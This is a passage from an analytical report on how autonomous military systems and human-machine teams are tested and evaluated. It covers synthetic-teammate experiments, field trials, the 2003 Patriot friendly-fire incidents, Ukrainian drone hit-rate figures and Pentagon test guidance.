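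For military systems, a negative team gain does not by itself justify removing the human. Commanders may be unable to use the machine alone for legal or safety reasons, and then they need to know whether the team does better than people alone. Average accuracy is also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. An officer who wrongly overrules a gun on 4% of harmless decisions but stops its one shot at a friendly aircraft would have a negative team gain, and most commanders would want to keep her. Individual results also varied widely, so neither average predicts how a particular crew will do with a particular weapon. Both analyses leave out tasks that people can do only with a machine.

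### Machines as members of a crew

In the experiments described so far, software advises or obeys a person. A machine can also take over one of the jobs in a crew, and then the others depend on it for information. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) compared three kinds of crew in a simulated drone mission, each with a pilot, a navigator and a sensor operator. Some crews consisted of novices, some included an expert who worked for the experimenters, and in some a program based on a model of human thinking did one of the jobs. The work was part of a project that ran from 2011 to 2016 and is described in *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016).

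*Human–Autonomy Teaming*, a review of the field, reports that crews with the program performed about as well as novice crews and worse than crews with the expert. Good crews in this task tend to anticipate what the others need and send information before anyone asks for it, but crews with the program did this less than all-human crews. Their overall performance did not reveal this weakness, which is good evidence for IDA's argument about mission outcomes. In another experiment with the same set-up, the program responded more slowly to changes and the crews took longer to process each target.

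Weak anticipation matters most when something unexpected happens. *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, a review published in October 2026, finds that crews with a machine member score significantly lower than all-human crews on coordinated awareness of the situation and have more trouble reorganising when they meet something new. Much of this evidence comes from one line of drone experiments, and the programs used in the early experiments were far less capable than current AI. A modern language model might well send information without being asked, though it could also send too much.

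People may also behave differently because they believe that a crew member is a machine. In *The Impact of Perceived Autonomous Agents on Dynamic Team Behaviors*, Demir, McNeese and Cooke told some crews that their pilot was a synthetic agent and others that the pilot was a person working remotely. With this kind of comparison, experimenters can keep the pilot's abilities the same and measure the effect of what the crews were told.

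A 2026 experiment, *When robots reshape teams*, replaced a human navigator with a robot in search-and-rescue teams. Mission commanders trusted the robot less than the human, by about 0.7 standard deviations (d = 0.69). Safety officers showed no significant difference in trust, and neither group reported a significant change in workload. Teams found an average of 4.72 victims with the human navigator and 4.21 with the robot, also not a significant difference.

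The experiment was too small to show that the robot was as good. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.25 more victims with the robot to about 1.3 fewer. It therefore includes an average loss of one victim per mission, which would be serious.

### A minefield with simulated people

Real participants are expensive, so some researchers simulate the people too. *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems* (Singh and Szajnfarber, 2025) models a ground vehicle crossing an area with hidden bombs. A drone scans the road ahead, a human or an AI classifies it as clear or not, and a human or an AI then chooses the next road. The AI is faster, but its accuracy varies more with terrain.

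The humans in this simulation are sets of rules. In one arrangement, the simulated human has to approve the AI's classifications and takes over when the AI's confidence is below a threshold. The threshold drops a little after each correct classification, to represent growing trust, and rises by 20% after the vehicle hits a bomb. In another arrangement, the simulated human becomes more "paranoid" after a long run of clear roads.

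Singh and Szajnfarber compared about ten such arrangements with an AI working alone and a human working alone. Some teams' results fell outside the range between those two cases, so testing the AI and the human separately would not give a best and a worst case for every team. The same is plausible for real people, since in the bird experiment people and the AI together were more accurate than either alone.

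Enlarging the map, which Singh and Szajnfarber describe as a seemingly innocuous change, also altered how some arrangements compared with others, even though the density of bombs and the confidence of the human and the AI stayed the same. One possible reason is that a longer journey gives the trust threshold more time to drop. If so, the comparison could also change when a real army moves from a short test course to a long supply route.

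The simulation shows that changing the human's role can alter the results even when the technology stays the same. It does not show which role is best for real soldiers, because nobody has established that their trust follows the simulation's rules. The reported statistical significance adds little, because running the simulation more times can make almost any difference between simulated teams significant. The most useful next step would be to test real people on the same task in the few arrangements where the simulated results changed most.

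### Tracing how a team fails

When a team fails, testers need to find where the problem began. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose looking for possible sources of failure before anyone builds the system. Engineers diagram what the human and the machine each observe, decide and do, and mark every point where information passes between them. At each point they consider what could go wrong on either side.

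The human's behavior can be use, misuse, abuse or disuse, depending on whether she uses the machine's output as its designers intended. Engineers ask how accurate the machine's output is, whether its errors follow a pattern, and whether it gives the same answer twice. They also ask how much a small change in the input alters the output, how the machine handles uncertainty, and how well it performs near the edge of the conditions it was designed for.

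Larwood and colleagues describe a hypothetical airport where an AI recommends the order in which aircraft should land. The recommended order changes every few seconds, too fast for the controller to make sense of it. She may then ignore the AI altogether, which is disuse, or follow its recommendation without understanding it, which is misuse. The same fault in the AI can therefore produce opposite human errors, and retraining the controller would fix neither if the order kept changing.

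Because the example is an illustration rather than an experiment, the list of failures cannot show how often each one happens, but it can help testers decide what to record. At the imaginary airport, they would log every change in the recommended order and every decision by the controller. They could then check whether she began to ignore the AI after the changes became frequent.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

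Counting the suggestions people accept and reject is a better measure than a trust questionnaire, although questionnaires are easy to give and do not interrupt the task. In the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, trust in the agent's decisions and people's ability to judge when to rely on it both rose with the fullest display. In Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment, higher trust seems to have gone with worse reliance. People accepted the fewest bad suggestions when the agent gave only its reasoning, which was also when they reported the least trust. The differences in trust were small, but a designer who relied on the questionnaire would have picked a display that led people to accept more bad suggestions.

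High trust can also result from good performance rather than cause it. In *Understanding the Role of Trust in Human-Autonomy Teaming*, McNeese, Demir and colleagues found that trust was related to team performance in a drone task where a person secretly played the autonomous crew member. Crews that do well have good reason to trust each other, so such a correlation does not show that raising trust would improve their performance.

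Behaviour can also be misleading, because an operator who accepts a plan within two seconds may have judged it expertly or may not have read it. To tell the difference, experimenters have to include enough wrong plans. Mercado and colleagues made the first plan wrong in three missions out of eight. If a real agent were wrong once in a hundred recommendations, testers would have to present about 3,000 recommendations to observe 30 decisions about wrong ones. Raising the error rate saves time, but it probably makes people more suspicious than they would be in service. Participants rejected 81% of the wrong plans, but they may well reject fewer from a machine that is almost always right.

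A questionnaire has a clearer advantage for measuring workload. A dispatcher may keep all her deliveries on schedule while working as hard as she can, and only her report would show that she could not handle another truck. The standard questionnaire, NASA's Task Load Index, asks about six aspects of workload. Experimenters can check the answers by giving people a second task. Olsen and Goodrich describe a study in which people did mental arithmetic while driving a robot, and solved many more problems when the robot was more autonomous. Situation awareness is easier to test directly, because questions like "What will the robot do next?" have right answers. But pausing a simulation to ask them may remind people to pay attention to things they would otherwise have ignored.

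### Student volunteers and trained crews

Olsen and Wood first paid individual students to operate their robots, but some didn't try hard, and videotapes showed that they could easily have managed more robots. When Olsen and Wood switched to races with cash prizes, fan-out was much higher and more uniform. A low score from experiment participants may therefore reflect boredom, which is less likely to affect a crew under fire.

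Participants' skill also affects the results. The students had about 30 minutes of practice with each type of robot, and none worked with the robots for more than two hours, so they had no time to develop better strategies. In the synthetic-teammate experiment, the program looked as good as a human when compared with novices, but not when compared with a crew that included an expert. An army that compared it only with students might wrongly conclude that it could replace a trained crew member. In the 2026 meta-analysis, crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, gained less from AI than other participants, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant difference between types of participant.

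Trained crews are difficult to use in experiments because there are few of them and their time is expensive. An experiment with eight operators can detect only large effects, while a university can recruit enough students to detect much smaller ones. Experienced operators also have habits from their current equipment, which can put a new display at a disadvantage. Training does not prevent every mistake in relying on automation either. The Patriot batteries that fired on friendly aircraft in 2003 had trained crews.

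Student participants are most useful for comparing two designs, because boredom and inexperience affect both. If one display leads students to reject many more bad plans than another, the better display is probably worth testing on soldiers. Absolute figures, such as four trucks per dispatcher or 81% of bad plans rejected, should come from the people who will do the job, after normal training and preferably near the end of a long shift.

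## What field trials and combat records show

Field trials test autonomous systems on real terrain, and combat adds tired crews and an enemy who is trying to win. But testers have less control under these conditions. They cannot rerun a battle with one condition changed, and they often cannot establish exactly what happened in it.

### Blind runs on unfamiliar ground

In the early 2000s, DARPA's Perception for Off-Road Robotics (PerceptOR) programme included one of the more careful field trials of unmanned vehicles, which had to find their own way across country. *The DARPA PerceptOR evaluation experiments* (Krotkov, Fish, Jackel and colleagues, 2007) describes the six experiments. A group independent of the developers ran them and gave the developers little advance knowledge of the courses. The operators could not see a course until testing on it had finished. An operator who has walked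 a course knows where the ditch is and can unknowingly help the vehicle avoid it.

The evaluation covered 296 runs, 130 kilometres and 110 hours, so an average run was about 440 metres long and took 22 minutes. Over the programme, emergency stops per kilometre fell by a factor of 22, data sent to the vehicles per kilometre fell by a factor of 46, and data they sent back per kilometre fell by a factor of 3. By the end, the most reliable system typically drove through desert at 66 centimetres per second, about half of walking pace, and covered 90% of the distance by itself. *Toward Reliable Off Road Autonomous Vehicles Operating in Challenging Environments* (Kelly, Stentz and colleagues, 2004), a paper by one of the development teams, also lists the share of waypoints reached among the measures.

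The fall in uplink data makes it more likely that emergency stops fell because the vehicles improved. If operators had simply become more willing to let the vehicles run, stops would also have fallen, but the vehicles probably wouldn't have needed so many fewer instructions.

### Interventions per kilometre

Testers count interventions, such as emergency stops and operator takeovers, and divide by the distance driven. This rate is easy to collect and includes some of the failures that a breakdown log omits, such as when a truck in perfect working order heads for a ravine and the operator has to stop it.

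The intervention rate also depends on how cautious the operator is. Suppose that the water truck gets into 20 doubtful situations over 10 kilometres and would crash in four of them. A cautious operator stops it all 20 times, which gives two interventions per kilometre and no crashes. A bolder operator stops it five times, including three of the four times it would have crashed, which gives 0.5 interventions per kilometre and one crash. The bolder operator's record looks four times better on this measure. Testers therefore need to report collisions alongside interventions, and ideally have someone review each stop and estimate what would have happened without it.

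Terrain can matter even more. If the truck needs 2.2 interventions per kilometre in woods and 0.1 in desert, an army that moved its trials from the woods to the desert would record a 22-fold improvement without changing the software. There is no reason to think PerceptOR's independent testers did this, but readers couldn't rule it out from the ratio alone. A ratio also doesn't show how good the vehicles became. A drop from 22 stops per kilometre to one is the same ratio as a drop from 2.2 to 0.1, but on a ten-kilometre supply run the first truck would still stop ten times and the second once.

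The share of distance driven autonomously has a similar gap, because it doesn't count the number of rescues. A truck that needs one 100-metre rescue in every kilometre scores 90%, and so does one that needs ten rescues of ten metres each. The second would take far more of a dispatcher's attention, because she would have to work out what had gone wrong ten times instead of once.

### Robots that broke every few hours

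Broken parts were still a serious obstacle for many field robots of that period. Carlson's master's thesis, *Analysis of How Mobile Robots Fail in the Field* (2004), examined 44 representative failures from 13 studies of ground robots for urban combat and search and rescue. The mean time between failures was between 6 and 20 hours, depending on what counted as a failure. If the failure rate were constant, a robot would have a 43% chance of finishing a five-hour mission at the lower figure and a 78% chance at the higher one, so the definition of failure alone could decide whether it passed.

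Common problems included unstable control systems, short radio range in cities, and bodies and moving parts that engineers had designed and tested for only a narrow range of conditions. Carlson also counted human failures and found that slips, in which the operator intended the right action but did something else, were more common than mistakes, in which the operator intended the wrong action. In one of the studies, 94% of failures halted the robot's task until someone finished the repair.

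*How UGVs physically fail in the field* (Carlson and Murphy, 2005) draws on 10 studies of 15 models. One covers the rescue work at the World Trade Center, and another follows 13 robots in regular use for two years. Those 13 averaged about 8 hours between failures and were available less than half the time, which implies that a typical failure put a robot out of action for longer than it had been running.

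The traditional measures were the right place to start for such machines, because a robot that is usually under repair has little opportunity to make bad decisions. *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* extends the mean time to failure so that it varies with operating conditions. This addresses part of the terrain problem, but the extended measure would still need separate data from each kind of terrain.

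### Matching live runs with simulated ones

Field trials can also check a simulator. Comparing which runs fail is a stronger check than comparing overall success rates. Suppose that testers drive 100 live runs, recreate each one in simulation, and see 10 failures in each set. If only two of the runs that failed live also failed in simulation, the simulator matched the overall failure rate but predicted individual failures hardly better than chance, which would match one on average. A developer who used it to find faults would mostly fix the wrong ones. The French civilian robot described earlier is more encouraging, because simulation reproduced most of the particular failures that its engineers had seen in the field.

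A live trial can differ from combat in its software as well as its setting. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, cites work by Rebecca Slayton showing that missile defence systems need very different software settings for field tests and for real use. A good test result may therefore come from a configuration that no crew will use in combat.

### The Patriot in automatic mode

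Some of the best-documented evidence on highly automated weapons in combat comes from the US Army's Patriot missile system. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and tracks more ambiguous. Early studies found its software too brittle for automatic use against aircraft, and the first official guidance was not to use it that way. In the 1991 Gulf War, however, Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for people to direct each engagement. Crews switched to automatic, and the Army came out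 of the war with a trust in that mode that Hawley considers unwarranted.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot battalions "operated reliably" in Iraq in 2003. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Eight of those engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. In the same few weeks, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft, killing three people, and an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery, mistaking it for an enemy one.

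### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq as it descended towards an air base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The crew were watching for ballistic missiles when they saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent a coded signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, but received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

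The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, only one of which was a broken component, and that was in the aircraft. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. It had passed a check before the engines started, but there was no firm evidence that it had answered any signal during the mission.

The other factors concerned how people had designed, equipped, trained and directed the forces. The Patriot's software identified anti-radiation missiles by criteria broad enough to cover those available anywhere in the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and the Tornado's descent met those criteria. The coalition also used a second, unencrypted set of identification codes, but nobody had loaded it into this battery. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about what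 else was in the sky. Their training had covered generic threats but not how to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

The American investigation put more weight on the failed transponder. US Central Command blamed it for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed existing procedures, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013) instead applies a theory in which accidents can come from unsafe interactions between parts that all work, so high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. The Tornado case does not fit either view well. The transponder did fail, and the British inquiry concluded that a reply from it would have prevented the shot. But with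 narrower criteria, or perhaps another minute's delay, the same failure would have been harmless.

### The F-16 and the F/A-18

In the second incident, a day or two later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the F-16's pilot fired a missile at the radar. Nobody was hurt. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003), an unofficial account, reports that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic. It says the radar was damaged, whereas *Machine Failing* says the pilot destroyed the battery.

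After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any shot. According to Hawley, they kept the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone readied a launcher. On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no missile, and investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the predicted position, detected a Navy F/A-18 and hit it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

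The official summary differs, at least as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Two batteries and a command centre each took the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered two missiles launched. The summary did not explain how the operators confused a plane with something much faster. Hawley writes that an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director, while Central Command announced that nobody would be disciplined.

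*Machine Failing* offers a possible link between the two accounts. When Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks. If that happened here, the second battery's report did not independently confirm the first, because the two radars produced the error together. The operators were right to think that agreement between sensors is usually reassuring, but they had no way of knowing that interference between the radars might have caused it here.

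### What a failure log would have contained

A log of broken Patriot parts would have been nearly useless for explaining these incidents.

| Incident | What contributed | Would it appear in a log of broken Patriot parts? |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado | Faulty transponder | No, it was part of the aircraft |
| Tornado | Missile criteria that a descending aircraft could meet | No, the software ran as written |
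| Tornado | Identification codes not loaded | No |
| Tornado | Communications equipment still in transit | No, it was absent and not broken |
| F-16 | Battery reportedly left on automatic with nobody at the controls | No |
| F/A-18 | False missile track | Perhaps, if someone recorded it as a radar fault |
| F/A-18 | An order to get ready that caused a launch | No |

Even if the two wrong shots were counted as failures, the hourly failure rate would not be alarming. The Defense Science Board gives the deployment as about 60 firing units over 30 days. If all of them ran around the clock, they accumulated about 43,200 hours, or one wrong shot per 21,600 hours, which would be a very good failure rate for a radar.

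An earlier Patriot disaster shows that hours of operation can matter, though not in the way a constant failure rate assumes. In 1991 a battery failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. *Machine Failing* recounts that a timing error made the software's tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. One long test session would have revealed the problem better than a thousand hours of short sessions.

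Testers had found some of the weaknesses behind the 2003 incidents. Operational tests had identified the risk that Patriots would mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, according to *Machine Failing*, but the Army neither corrected it nor included it in training. The encrypted identification system had performed poorly in many exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that this had never led to a lasting repair. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) described electronic identification as having "low reliability". Pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. Counting lock-ons per hundred friendly flights could have warned the Army before anyone died, although it would still have had to act on the warning.

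### Eleven firings and 41,000 flights

The Patriot's friendly-fire rate depends on which events are counted. In *Not by widgets alone* (2011), Hawley counts 11 engagements by American units, of which two, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* gives three out of 12, or 25%, because it includes the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot was the target. Two shootdowns in the war's 41,000 coalition flights is a rate of one per 20,500 flights. The Defense Science Board estimates that Patriots had millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft, which would make the rate per sighting lower still.

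Each of these denominators is valid for a different purpose. A pilot wants to know the risk per flight, while a commander deciding whether to trust the next launch warning cares more about the share of launches that were mistakes. That share is very uncertain. Even if the 11 engagements had been a random sample, which they were not, the 95% confidence interval around 18% would run from about 2% to 52%.

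The Defense Science Board also found that the largely automatic protocol, and the training to trust it, suited a heavy missile attack and not a war in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Some invented figures make the reason clear. Suppose that the system recognises every real missile but also mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights that gives about 4.1 false missiles, alongside nine real ones:

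share of warnings that are false = 4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31%

In a war with the same flights and 900 enemy missiles, the share would be 4.1 / 904.1, or less than 0.5%. With the same software and error rate, a crew who fired at every warning would be wrong nearly a third of the time in the first war but almost never in the second. Laboratory measures of reliance have the same problem, because people's habits depend on how often the machine has been wrong before.

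According to Hawley, the Army responded by adding a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to each engagement, and by including incidents like those of 2003 in training. Yet similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of software upgrades, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley is not neutral, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992, but the Defense Science Board also concluded that operators needed more control. Similar confusion has occurred with systems other than Patriot. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes a more recent Navy investigation into how an American force shot down its own jet after mistaking it for an anti-ship cruise missile.

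### Hit rates for drones in Ukraine

Patriot crews fired 11 times in a month, whereas Ukraine uses drones by the hundred thousand, so it ought to be easier to measure what autonomy adds to the drones. This autonomy is fairly simple. According to UNIAN (2026), a Ukrainian news agency relaying a Business Insider report, a person finds a target and marks it for the drone's camera. Software then corrects the drone's course, and the drone continues towards the target if the radio link breaks. Russian jamming can break the link, as can a steep dive that makes the drone's antenna lose the satellite.

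Kateryna Bondar writes in CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that autonomous navigation raises the "target engagement success rate" from 10–20% to around 70–80%, as quoted in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* (2025). The software guides the drone over the last 100 to 1,000 metres. It is not clear from the quoted sentence who counted the hits, how many attacks there were or how heavy the jamming was.

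The missing denominator could greatly change the result. If Ukrainian crews launched 100 guided drones, lost 40 on the way, and hit targets with 75% of the remaining 60, the success rate would be 75% for drones that reached the last kilometre and 45% for all drones launched. If the old figure of 10–20% counted every launch and the new one counted only final approaches, the comparison would exaggerate the improvement.

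The choice of targets also matters. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* reported that AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks, so crews might have saved them for easier, stationary targets. Crews might also have used them on targets that were otherwise out of reach. In The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones*, a pilot with the call sign Mex describes hitting what looked like a tank about 20 kilometres away, and says this would have been impossible without the extra guidance. His account is useful evidence of how the software helps, but a success rate cannot be calculated from one successful strike.

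In 2024 the guided drones were also rare, at about 10,000 out of nearly two million, so they may have gone to the best units. But Euromaidan Press reports that operators can learn to use these systems in 30 minutes to a day, so skill may matter less than with ordinary drones.

CSIS describes strikes with autonomous navigation as three to four times more likely to succeed, which is near the low end of the range its percentages imply. Going from 20% to 70% is a factor of 3.5, and going from 10% to 80% is a factor of 8. Breaking Defense (2025) calculated that adding autonomous navigation to about a million drones, half of those Ukraine bought in 2025, would increase killing power twelvefold. That figure is hard to reproduce, because even with the most favourable percentages, a fleet in which half the drones hit 10% of the time and half hit 80% would average 45%, or 4.5 times the original rate.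 To reach twelve, Ukraine would also have had to buy more than two and a half times as many drones.

Published figures for shooting down drones have the same problems. UA.News' *Ukraine's Air Defense Forces Shoot Down 60–80% of Russian Jet Drones* gives the Ukrainian General Staff's count over three months. The average was close to 60%, and the 80% in the headline came from individual attacks. Piloted fighter aircraft made many of the shoot-downs, so the figure is not a success rate for autonomous interceptors.

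| Published figure | Who counted | What counted as success | Out of how many | Jamming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20% rising to 70–80% (CSIS) | Not stated with the figure | A successful "target engagement" | Not stated with the figure | Given as a reason for the improvement, but not measured |
| 41 Russian aircraft hit in June 2025 (UNIAN) | Ukraine | An aircraft hit | A total, not a rate | Some drones lost their signal |
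| Nearly 60% on average, 80% in some attacks (UA.News) | Ukraine's General Staff | A jet drone shot down | Jet drones over three months, number not given | Not stated |

Terminal guidance probably helps a lot, because drones often lose their links and the software deals directly with that problem. Ukraine's armed forces, who have far better records than outsiders, also wanted it on half of the drones they bought. But the published rates are too loosely defined to predict how the same drones would perform with another army or against a different kind of jamming.

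### The attacks that are hardest to record

Autonomy makes some combat records less reliable. Terminal guidance is most valuable after a drone has lost contact with its operator, which is also when its video stops. Unless a second drone is watching, nobody may know whether the first one hit. If crews leave out attacks with unknown results, and hits are easier to confirm than misses because they cause visible fires, the recorded success rate will be too high. If 100 attacks produce 30 confirmed hits, 20 confirmed misses and 50 unknown results, the success rate among known results is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 80%.

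Secrecy further limits the available evidence. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, and even the board's members often lacked the data to determine exact causes. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its findings on the F/A-18. Armed forces have good reasons to conceal weaknesses from an enemy, but the same secrecy hides them from allies flying in the same airspace and prevents outsiders from checking favourable numbers.

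The Patriot case combined a missing radio, an unreported transponder fault, a recently improvised procedure and a crew under fire. No laboratory experiment had included that combination, and few experimenters would have thought to test it. Field records are very good evidence that a kind of failure is possible, but much weaker evidence of how common it is or whether a different machine would have avoided it.

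### Letting combat decide what to buy

The Pentagon now intends to base purchases on such evidence. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched Project Agincourt to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic systems. Owen West and Max Strasiser wrote in a letter of 19 October, reported by MeriTalk, that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" will determine which systems the Pentagon scales up and which it cuts. The project is to produce a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. Regional commanders will be able to choose their own mix of systems. The letter gives no start date for operational testing.

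There is a good case for testing equipment with the soldiers who will use it, since a system they can operate in mud and under jamming has passed a harder test than one that meets its specification on paper. Hawley has long argued that the Army should test equipment together with its crew and organisation, because testing the hardware alone gives a biased picture. One could even argue that an army has no need to separate the machine from the crew, since it will always use them together.

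Buying more of a system changes both the crew and the opponent. The first hundred drones may go to enthusiasts fighting an enemy who has never seen them, but by the time ordinary units receive the next hundred thousand, the enemy will have had time to study the wreckage. To predict how well a system will scale, the Pentagon needs to know how much of its early success came from enthusiastic crews and how much from the enemy's unfamiliarity with it.

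Suppose that a veteran unit uses Drone A under light jamming and hits 72% of its targets, while a new unit uses Drone B under heavy jamming and hits 45%. On combat performance alone, Drone A wins easily. Now suppose that an exercise gives both drones to both units under both levels of jamming, with these invented results:

| Crew and jamming | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans, light | 72% | 75% |
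| New crew, light | 60% | 63% |
| Veterans, heavy | 30% | 57% |
| New crew, heavy | 18% | 45% |
| Average | 45% | 60% |

Drone B is better in every row. The combat record compared the top left result with the bottom right one, so Drone A looked better because of its crew and easy conditions. The exercise also showed that jamming hurts Drone A far more than an inexperienced crew does, so its makers know to improve its resistance to jamming.

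Exercises can separate the machine's effect on performance from the crew's if testers rotate crews between systems, preferably in random order. Reliably detecting a difference as large as that between success rates of 45% and 60% would take roughly 170 attacks with each drone, which is affordable for cheap drones but not for Patriot missiles. Testers can also partly separate the opponent's effect by having the same opposing team face every system. The team should be free to change its tactics and have equal time to study each system. Otherwise, the system tested last will face the best-prepared opponent.

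Combat offers much less of this control. Commanders will send the drone they trust most on the missions that matter most, and the enemy will concentrate on countering whichever system does the most damage, so a very good drone may show a falling hit rate. In Zambian Observer's *Ukrainian Drone Pilots Admit Struggling to Catch Russia’s New High-Speed Jet Drones*, "Ramses", the commander of a Ukrainian counter-drone squadron, said that intercepting fast jet drones depended on luck, the pilot's skill and the target slowing down to turn. An analyst with only the total number of interceptions could not tell how much each factor contributed. A unit with two types of drone and no reason to prefer either could alternate them between similar missions, which would make the comparison fairer without putting anyone at greater risk. Giving each region its own mix of systems, as Project Agincourt proposes,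 will make comparisons across regions harder unless some units in each region use the same equipment.

Even well-designed exercises will provide little evidence about rare disasters. If a system completed 200 engagements without firing at a friendly aircraft, the 3 / n rule would support only the conclusion that it probably does so in fewer than 1.5% of engagements. Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in a war with 41,000 coalition flights, and a drone that won every competition could have a flaw that appears just as rarely.

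## Which measures test organisations recommend and use

The Pentagon already had rules and guidance for testing autonomous systems when it launched Project Agincourt. These documents show what officials ask testers to measure, and the testers' reports show some of what they measured. Neither proves that a measure works, because an office can recommend a method that nobody has checked against results in the field.

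### Rules without numbers

The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook excerpts the American directive on autonomous weapons, which contains some of the strictest test rules. Senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development and again before forces field it. Testers must run developmental and operational tests, analyse unanticipated behaviour, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. After the first operational test, any further change to the system requires more testing to make sure it has not weakened critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that would require new tests.

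None of these rules sets a numerical threshold. Testers have to verify that the AI in a weapon is "robust according to design requirements", so each programme's own requirements determine how much robustness is enough. Two guns could both comply even if only one kept working in heavy smoke. The rules date from 2023, and the president has since ordered the department to update them.

International guidance is more general still. According to the guidebook, 58 states, including Britain, Australia and France, have endorsed a 2023 declaration on the responsible military use of AI. The declaration calls for rigorous testing within well-defined uses and throughout a system's life. Russia, China and India have not endorsed it. Richard and colleagues cite a 2026 definition from Britain's Ministry of Defence, which describes testing and evaluation as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence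 to understand systems, improve them, and assure that they are safe and fit for purpose. Both a count of breakdowns and a test of flexibility would fit that definition.

### What the guidebook recommends

The guidebook offers test teams non-binding advice. It covers 29 methods, including growth curves and boundary searches, and recommends judging an autonomous system mainly by its effectiveness in a mission. It recommends measures of performance mainly for the AI inside the system.

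One method is task-based certification, in which testers approve a system for particular tasks and add more as it improves, much as armies qualify people in stages. The water truck might get a certificate for dirt roads in daylight this year and one for night driving next year. For each task, testers choose measures such as accuracy, time taken and safety, and they withhold the certificate if the evidence is too weak. This usefully limits what anyone can claim, because a certificate for daylight driving does not cover jamming, whereas "passed operational testing" might seem to.

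The comparison with people is also the method's weak point. An examiner who watches someone drive well on ten roads can expect competence on an eleventh, because we have long experience of how human skills carry over. We lack that experience with the truck, which might drive well on ten roads and stop permanently at a shadow on the eleventh. Tasks and conditions can also interact. Separate certificates for driving at night and driving with a muddy camera don't establish that a truck can drive at night with a muddy camera, and 20 such conditions would give 190 pairs to test.

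The department says task-based certification leads to better designs and lower costs, but cites no trial of it. The only resource it lists for the method is a 2014 framework for writing the requirements of information systems, which suggests that there is little published experience of certifying military robots this way. It does report a result for another method, a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. A team applied this analysis to an unmanned aircraft controlled by a neural network, after the aircraft had been through the mandatory safety reviews. They found 50 more safety-critical issues and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. This is good evidence that the reviews had missed safety issues, but the number of issues found does not measure how safe the aircraft was afterwards.

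The guidebook also recommends human performance baselines, in which testers measure how well people do a task and expect the machine to match or beat them. Commanders often need this comparison. If crewed trucks complete 88% of deliveries on a dangerous road, an autonomous truck that completes 85% may be worth having because it puts no driver at risk, yet both would fail a fixed requirement of 95%. But the department acknowledges that a relevant human standard may not exist, and its tools for setting one are still in development. Even when the averages are equal, the risks can differ, because trucks with the same software may all fail at once, which human drivers rarely do.

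For human-machine teams, the guidebook recommends measuring whether roles are clear, whether each member understands the situation, and whether information arrives in time. The tests should vary with the person's role. If she approves each action, testers focus on whether the screen gives her the information she needs to decide. If she only supervises, they check whether the system alerts her to anomalies and whether she can respond. If she is not involved during the mission, they check whether the system stays within her instructions.

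The department admits that its models and measures for such teams are "not yet comprehensive or mature". It says that current tests tend to be single-use cases that don't show how well people and machines work as partners, and that measuring reaction time and accuracy may leave out much of what matters.

### Comparing people, AI and both together

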